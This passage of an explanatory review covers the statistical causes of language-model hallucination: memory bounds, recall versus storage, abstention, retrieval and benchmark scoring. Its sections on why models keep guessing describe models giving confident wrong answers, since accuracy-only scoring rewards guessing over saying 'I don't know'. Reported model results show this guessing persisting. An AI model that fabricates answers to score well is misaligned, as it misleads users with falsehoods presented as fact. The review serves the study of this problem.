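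These estimates are rough and probably too high. Ye and colleagues kept a question about later events only if all three models had failed it without answer options, which lowers the scores in the last row. They also searched only for exact names, so they could have missed other mentions of the same entity. Even so, the results suggest that real models fail on many facts that the ideal learner would get right, and that larger models fail on fewer of them.

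### Restating one source

If a fact appears in only one document, a developer can create more exposures by having a language model rewrite that document. Allen-Zhu and Li compared three ways to reach 1,000 exposures: repeating one biography of each person 1,000 times, using a new wording almost every time, and repeating each of 40 rewrites by the language model LLaMA 2 25 times. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter in all three cases. It was slightly lower with a single wording because the trained model used some of its capacity to memorize sentence structure.

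Varying the wording made a bigger difference to recall. In their earlier experiments with a single wording, a model could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. With varied wordings, it could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" after some further training on questions and answers.

In this artificial setting, a model could therefore learn a fact from one source, provided its training data included the fact in many different wordings. The result doesn't show how many rewrites a large model would need when the fact is surrounded by trillions of words about other things. The experiments with useless text suggest that 100 exposures might be far too few. The rewriting model can also introduce errors, as Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge.

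Rewriting Chen's birthday notice a thousand times may ensure that a real model memorizes it, but it adds no information about the 45 residents whose notices never appeared.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate failures of storage from failures of recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers are likely to include in their training text. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that text. Two of the questions reversed the order in the article. For example, if the article gives the club where a band first played, a reversed question asks which band first played at that club.

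In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the models did not store fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. But failures of recall became more common as the models stored more, reaching about 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Results were worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones.

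When models designed for reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. We would expect this if reasoning mostly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

The experiment may overstate how often recall is the problem. A model may pass the storage test by guessing from the preceding text, and it fails the knowledge test if it gets even one of four answers wrong. Facts covered in Wikipedia are also much better documented than a stranger's birthday, so storage may still be the larger problem for facts that appear only once in training.

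### Model size and rare facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models without search access on 1,400 facts at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest facts included the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The gain was 30 points at the fourth level but only 2 at the seventh.

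Newer models were hardly more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had become more compact at the rate one well-known estimate gives for general ability, accuracy would have risen by 1.3 points a month. This result fits the theory, because a fact that follows no rule can't be compressed by finding a better rule.

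The relation between size and accuracy is probably less regular than it appears. Li graded questions by which of six increasingly capable reference models could answer them, and discarded any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This filter favors questions on which larger models do better.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern for academic references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked them against bibliographic databases. For 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. In their fitted formula, ten times as many parameters help about as much as 1,600 times as many publications.

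Larger models also correctly recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. This supports the explanation by Kalai and colleagues that models invent references because they store the real ones poorly.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications. It scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. Smith and colleagues extrapolate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. But that topic is also a harder test, because a model has to know ten of the 32 publications, whereas it can choose any ten of the million or so on climate change.

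Neither study counted how often the facts appeared in the models' training text. Some of the remaining errors on the most obscure questions may therefore be about facts that were absent from that text, and no increase in size would correct those errors. Smith and colleagues also point out that the quality of training data changes from one generation of models to the next, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

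### A floor set by memory

If the training text contained every fact, the missing mass would be zero and the statistical floor would disappear. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proved that a model with too little memory would still accept false statements.

The setting is a closed world in which a random set of n claims, out of a much larger number of plausible ones, is true and the rest are false. The training data contains every true claim. The model must then give any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. With enough memory, it could score every claim correctly, since any claim it hasn't stored must be false.

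If the training text covers all 620,000 lunches in the earlier example, each with a million possible descriptions, a model with 20 bits per lunch can store every correct description exactly, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a model with only 10 bits per lunch can narrow them down to about 977. If it must recognize every true description, it has to accept all 977, of which 976 are false. It therefore accepts about one in 1,024 of the false descriptions.

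Theorem 3.1 covers the limit in which the number of facts grows and their share of all plausible claims shrinks to zero. It starts from chosen limits on the average error for true claims and for false ones. The memory required per fact, in bits, is then at least the smallest possible value of

KL(scores of true claims ‖ scores of false claims)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The minimum is taken over all pairs of score distributions that stay within the error limits, and some models achieve it.

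Theorem 4.1 applies this to log-loss, which is −ln x for a true claim with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. The best use of limited memory turns out to be unique. The model gives every true claim the same high score. It gives most false claims a score of zero, but gives a fraction q of them the same high score as the truths, where

memory per fact = log₂(1/q)

No cutoff on the score can then remove the false claims without also removing the true ones. A model that lost some facts completely would do worse, because log-loss heavily penalizes a score near zero on a true claim.

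Guo and Li tested this by training very small networks on a list of 15,145 random strings of letters. Some strings not on the list scored as high as strings on it. The difference between the two score distributions was only about 12% larger than the theoretical minimum for the networks' error rates, so the networks were using their memory almost as efficiently as possible. When the researchers put more weight on recognizing strings on the list, the networks accepted more strings that were not on it.

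Guo and Li assume complete data, so their floor comes from limited memory. The floor that Kalai and his co-authors derive comes from missing data and applies even with unlimited memory. A larger model lowers the memory floor quickly, because each additional bit per fact halves q. Going from 10 to 20 bits reduces q from about one in a thousand to one in a million.

It's hard to know how high this floor is for today's largest models. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for arbitrary facts can be much smaller than a model's total capacity, because learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training loss more than memorizing those facts does. The theorem also concerns judging claims, so q isn't the share of a model's own statements that are false. A model might accept a false description of a lunch when someone suggests it but hardly ever write it unprompted.

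### Recall against false acceptances

A model that says yes or no to each claim can accept fewer falsehoods if it also rejects some truths. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a simple formula for this trade in the same closed world. Let α be the recall (the share of true claims that the model accepts) and β the share of false claims it accepts. If the model's scores carry at most R bits of information per fact about which claims are true, then in the same limit, for any cutoff with α above zero, Theorem 3.3 gives

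β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

Here h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α), the function used earlier to count stored bits. Theorem 4.3 of Guo and Li gives essentially the same trade-off as a memory requirement. With 10 bits per fact, the formula gives:

| Recall | False claims accepted, at least | False descriptions accepted per lunch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 | 315 |
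| 75% | 1 in 22,000 | 46 |

Changing the cutoff moves a model from one row to another but can't improve both numbers at once. That requires more information per fact.

Both papers conclude that a model with limited memory can't eliminate false acceptances unless it rejects everything. This holds in the limit where the ratio of plausible claims to facts grows without bound. With a million possible descriptions per lunch, the model could instead store the lunches of 500 of the 1,000 people exactly, at 20 bits each, and reject every other claim. It would still average 10 bits per fact, and it would accept no falsehoods at a recall of 50%. As the number of possible descriptions grows, however, storing a fact exactly takes more bits, so the share of facts the model can store this way shrinks towards zero.

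### Rules and facts in one budget

Real models also have to learn rules. Xu and colleagues extend the closed world by letting rules generate new facts from arbitrary ones. For example, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training data are now a random sample of all these facts, so a claim the model hasn't seen may still be true.

They prove that the information a model holds about its training data is the sum of three amounts: what it knows about the rules, what it knows about the arbitrary facts given the rules, and what it has retained about which examples happened to be in the sample. Suppose the total is at most C bits and there are n₁ arbitrary facts. Theorem 4.1 of their paper states that a model which recognizes all of these facts must accept at least this share of false claims about them, when true claims are a vanishing fraction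 of the plausible ones:

β ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

C_rule is the least information needed to identify the rules with a given reliability. C_gen is the least information about the particular training sample that is consistent with the gap between the model's error on training examples and its error on new ones.

Suppose a model has 12 million bits for a million arbitrary facts and some rules, and retains nothing about the sample. If the rules take up 2 million bits, 10 bits remain for each fact, and the model accepts at least one false claim in 1,024. If the rules take up 4 million bits, 8 bits remain for each fact, and the minimum rises to one in 256. Rules can still be worth the space, because the model doesn't need to store the facts that can be derived from them.

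Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small networks trained on artificial data resembling family trees. They set the cutoff so that the networks accepted every true claim, then counted the false claims they also accepted. With the numbers of arbitrary and derived training facts held constant, networks of a given size accepted more false claims when the data contained more rules. Adding derived facts to the training data helped small and medium-sized networks only up to a point. Larger networks were less sensitive to the mixture. The experiments didn't measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts, so they support the direction of the effect in the theorem but don't test its formula.

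## Which ways around the bounds are open, and at what cost?

The lower bounds apply to a model that matches its training text, has no other source of information, and is asked questions whose answers follow no pattern. A system that doesn't meet one of these conditions can make fewer errors than the bounds allow, but it usually leaves some questions unanswered or uses more computation.

### Declining to answer

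A model can avoid the bounds by giving up calibration. The OpenAI preprint describes a system that looks up facts such as the chemical symbol for gold in a fixed table of questions and answers, and uses a calculator for arithmetic such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates, whatever the singleton rate.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system's δ (its miscalibration at the theorem's threshold) is large, as it was for the earlier model that abstained on every unseen question. In the birthday town, the table would hold five dates, and the system couldn't give the birthdays of the other 45 residents.

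That is a small loss when the alternative is a date that is wrong 364 times out of 365. Deciding when to abstain is harder. A table either has an entry or it doesn't, but a neural network stores some facts well and others poorly, so it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. OpenAI argues that this takes much less computation than answering correctly, and that it can even be easier for a small model. A model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, while a model that can answer some has to estimate its confidence each time.

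A well-calibrated base model already contains much of the information needed to decide when to abstain. It spreads its probability over 365 dates for a birthday it has never seen, giving each about 0.3%, but puts nearly all the probability on one date for a birthday it has stored. A developer can therefore make the system abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below some threshold. This rule works because the base model is calibrated, although the resulting system is no longer calibrated to the training text.

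### Further training

Developers teach models to abstain mostly after pretraining. This later training often rewards good responses instead of accurate predictions of text, so it no longer pushes δ towards zero.

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses. But the test used multiple-choice questions whose only plausible responses were A, B, C and D, so it doesn't show whether further training teaches a model to abstain.

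Newer figures do cover abstention. OpenAI compared two of its models in 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Both models had received further training, so such training can produce a model that nearly always guesses, like o4-mini, or one that abstains half the time, like GPT-5-mini. When they answered, GPT-5-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

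Further training is less suited to supplying missing facts. According to the OpenAI preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that training a finished model on new information can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later.

### Looking the fact up

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, which a model could look up even if it had never stored the name.

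The singleton bound applies to algorithms whose only information about the answers comes from the training examples. It doesn't apply to a system that consults a search engine or a database when someone asks a question. In the birthday town, such a system could use the register of births to look up the 45 residents missing from the newspaper sample.

The OpenAI preprint states that its error analysis also applies to models with search. That is true of the general theorem, which relates a model's error rate to how often it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. Search lowers the misclassification rate, because a system that can see the register can tell the right date from the wrong ones. The singleton bound also assumes that the answers are unavailable.

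With search, the unavoidable errors are on facts missing from both the training text and the searchable sources. Suppose the training text lacks the answers to 20% of questions, and search finds three quarters of them. The system must then guess or abstain on the remaining 5% of questions, which might include questions about unpublished birthdays. Search can also return a page that is wrong or about someone else with the same name, and it may not prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

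Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test with search, and 35% fewer on a test answered from memory. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how many errors search itself removed. The experiment with medical codes described earlier is better evidence of the effect of retrieval, because invented codes almost disappeared when the same models could choose from retrieved ones.

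### Working the fact out

The theorem for arbitrary facts also assumes that every possible answer to an unseen question is equally likely. That assumption fails if one of the 45 missing residents is Chen's twin. A model with that information can probably infer the twin's birthday from Chen's, even though the training text doesn't include it.

Weak clues help much less. Clues lower the error rate substantially only when they nearly determine the answer. Suppose a model knows every resident's zodiac sign, which narrows each birthday to about 30 dates. Its guesses are then right once in 30 times instead of once in 365. But if 20% of questions are about unseen birthdays, its error rate falls only from 19.9% to 19.3%.

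Inference also takes computation, sometimes more than anyone has. The OpenAI preprint gives the example of asking a model to decrypt a message. The message has definite content, but if the encryption is secure, no practical amount of reasoning will recover it without the key. The model can then predict the content no better than it could a stranger's birthday, so it should abstain.

### Changes that leave the floor in place

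Removing falsehoods from the training text stops a model from repeating them, so it can reduce errors such as common misconceptions. But the theorems assume error-free text, so cleaning alone can't remove the lower bound. Aggressive filtering could even raise it, for example by deleting a badly written page that has the only mention of someone's birthday.

For the reasons given earlier, the floor also survives a change of architecture and the addition of "I don't know" to the pretraining text.

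### Why models keep guessing

Developers have several ways to make models abstain, yet models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Abstaining is provably never the best choice when a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. An answer's expected score is then the probability that it is correct. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, so their probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. The proof makes no assumption about where the model gets its information, so it also applies when a search has failed.

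Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades responses on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user, which could include an abstention, and 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. A model may therefore score higher on WildBench by making something up than by abstaining.

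A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs L points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score only if p is above L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, above 75% when it is three points, and above 90% when it is nine.

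For purely arbitrary facts, ordinary scoring gives little reward for guessing. A model that guesses on 1,000 unseen birthdays will get fewer than three right on average. The reward is much larger when partial knowledge lets the model guess right a tenth or a third of the time.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores discourage a way of reducing hallucination. They ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a consistency check. For the check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

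The table shows the results without and with the check. The error rates come from subtracting the penalized score from the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

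GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but its error rate fell by 30. Its score would drop on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, but rise substantially on one that subtracts a point for each error. The same is true of the other three models.

The check should turn nearly all errors from evenly spread guesses into abstentions, since two independent guesses at an unseen birthday, for example, agree only one time in 365. Yet about a third of GPT-5's errors remained. The model often gave the same wrong answer twice, perhaps because it had mixed up two facts or because one wrong answer seemed much more plausible than the rest. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found noisy and incorrect labels in the original test and produced a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

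Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the consistency check raised it to 0.30. When errors carried no penalty, they told the models to always guess and used the check to pick the better of two answers. With the rules stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, so adopting it no longer lowered a model's score.

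But the models didn't become cautious enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

A separate comparison suggests that GPT-5-mini can tell fairly well when it should abstain. Under ordinary instructions, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told always to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, so only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct. Its accuracy was then higher than that of o4-mini, which had been ahead under ordinary instructions but got 20.2% right when told to guess.

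The experiment shows that accuracy scores can favor the less truthful version of a model, but not how often developers reject a more truthful version for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on this test was below that of o4-mini, so developers clearly consider other things too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from everyday use, because users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. The consistency check needs three calls to the model instead of one.

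### Abstention in more recent models

Later reports show that models still differ in how often they abstain, and that knowing more doesn't always make them more careful. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% of a set of difficult factual questions right without web search and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. So it expressed uncertainty on only about a third of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The model scored about 33 out of 100 on Anthropic's main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

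In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, describes a similar contrast for Claude Fable 5. On the AA-Omniscience test, the model recalled more facts than any other model tested, but it ranked 15th for how often it declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

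Some developers still publish accuracy alone. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a large gain in knowledge, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

### The cost in coverage

A model that abstains on everything it hasn't seen will never state a new truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied the conflict between avoiding falsehoods and covering all truths in a setting without probabilities. A learner has a possibly infinite list of languages, each an infinite set of strings, and one of the languages is the true one. An adversary reveals the true language's strings one by one, in any order. After each one, the learner must produce a new string, which is valid if it belongs to the true language.

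Mark Gold proved in 1967 that for many lists of candidate languages, no learner is guaranteed to settle on the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can still always reach a point after which every string it produces is valid.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this is possible. Suppose the true language is either all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen every integer from −3 to 10. If it produces 11, 12, 13 and so on, it will be right either way. But if the true language contains all integers, this learner will never produce a new negative number. To cover those, it would have to try −4, which is invalid if the language starts at −3. More examples don't remove the problem, because once −4 has appeared, the learner faces the same uncertainty about −5.

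Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has the same weakness. Early on, it can generate too broadly and produce invalid strings. Later, it may restrict itself to smaller and smaller parts of the true language. They left open whether every algorithm has to narrow its output in this way, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also discusses.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of interest, a model must give up coverage to avoid invalid strings. If examples are drawn at random and Gold's problem has no solution for a list, no model in a very broad class can eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones. This class includes all models that write one token at a time. If a model may give up coverage, its probability of failure falls exponentially as the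 number of examples grows.

Unlike the singleton bounds, these results hold even with unlimited data and for languages that follow simple rules, and they require no calibration. But they count a model as failing if it has any chance of producing an invalid string, so they don't show how often a model would state a falsehood.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both goals if it is given examples of invalid strings, labeled as invalid. In the example with whole numbers, learning that −4 is invalid would show that the numbers start at −3. They suggest that feedback on bad responses during further training could serve the same purpose.

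Such feedback is much less informative about arbitrary facts. If a user tells a model that a resident wasn't born on 4 July, 364 possible dates remain, whereas a single birthday notice would give the date. For birthdays, feedback is more useful for teaching the model to abstain than for teaching it the dates.

### Is hallucination inevitable for every computable model?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim more broadly that no training method or design can prevent a model from hallucinating. They treat a model as a computable function that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as another computable function that gives each question exactly one correct answer.

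Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They make a numbered list of models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and another of all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

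A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question n now differs from the answers that models 1 through n give to it. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question.

The proof takes the models as given and constructs a truth that makes them fail. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about have this structure, or how often a model would be wrong in practice. The definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. Because each question has only one correct answer, "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. The table of questions and answers in the OpenAI preprint would therefore count as hallucinating on nearly every question outside the table, although it never gives a false answer.

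Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it has no practical importance, because the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can be ones that hardly anyone asks. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many others wrong, but together those make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

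They prove that enough training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, provided that the training questions come from the same source as the users' questions and all the training answers are acceptable. Their algorithm memorizes questions with their answers and returns an empty response to any other question. If it stores all its training data, it can fail only on questions missing from that data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. For any fixed source, the missing mass approaches zero as the data grow.

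This agrees with the singleton bounds, which also fall as the missing mass shrinks. Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's theorem aside because they take it to be about training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. But Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution they use to judge the model, and the falsehoods in their theorem arise because the sample is finite.

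No fixed amount of data is enough for every source. Suzuki and colleagues provide a formula for a sufficient amount that developers can use if they know roughly how long users' questions are. This amount grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples. They note that realistic assumptions about language would reduce this number, though such assumptions help little with arbitrary facts.

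The memorizing algorithm's empty response counts as a hallucination in this proof unless it is an acceptable answer. If the empty response counted as an abstention, the algorithm would never hallucinate, however little data it had.
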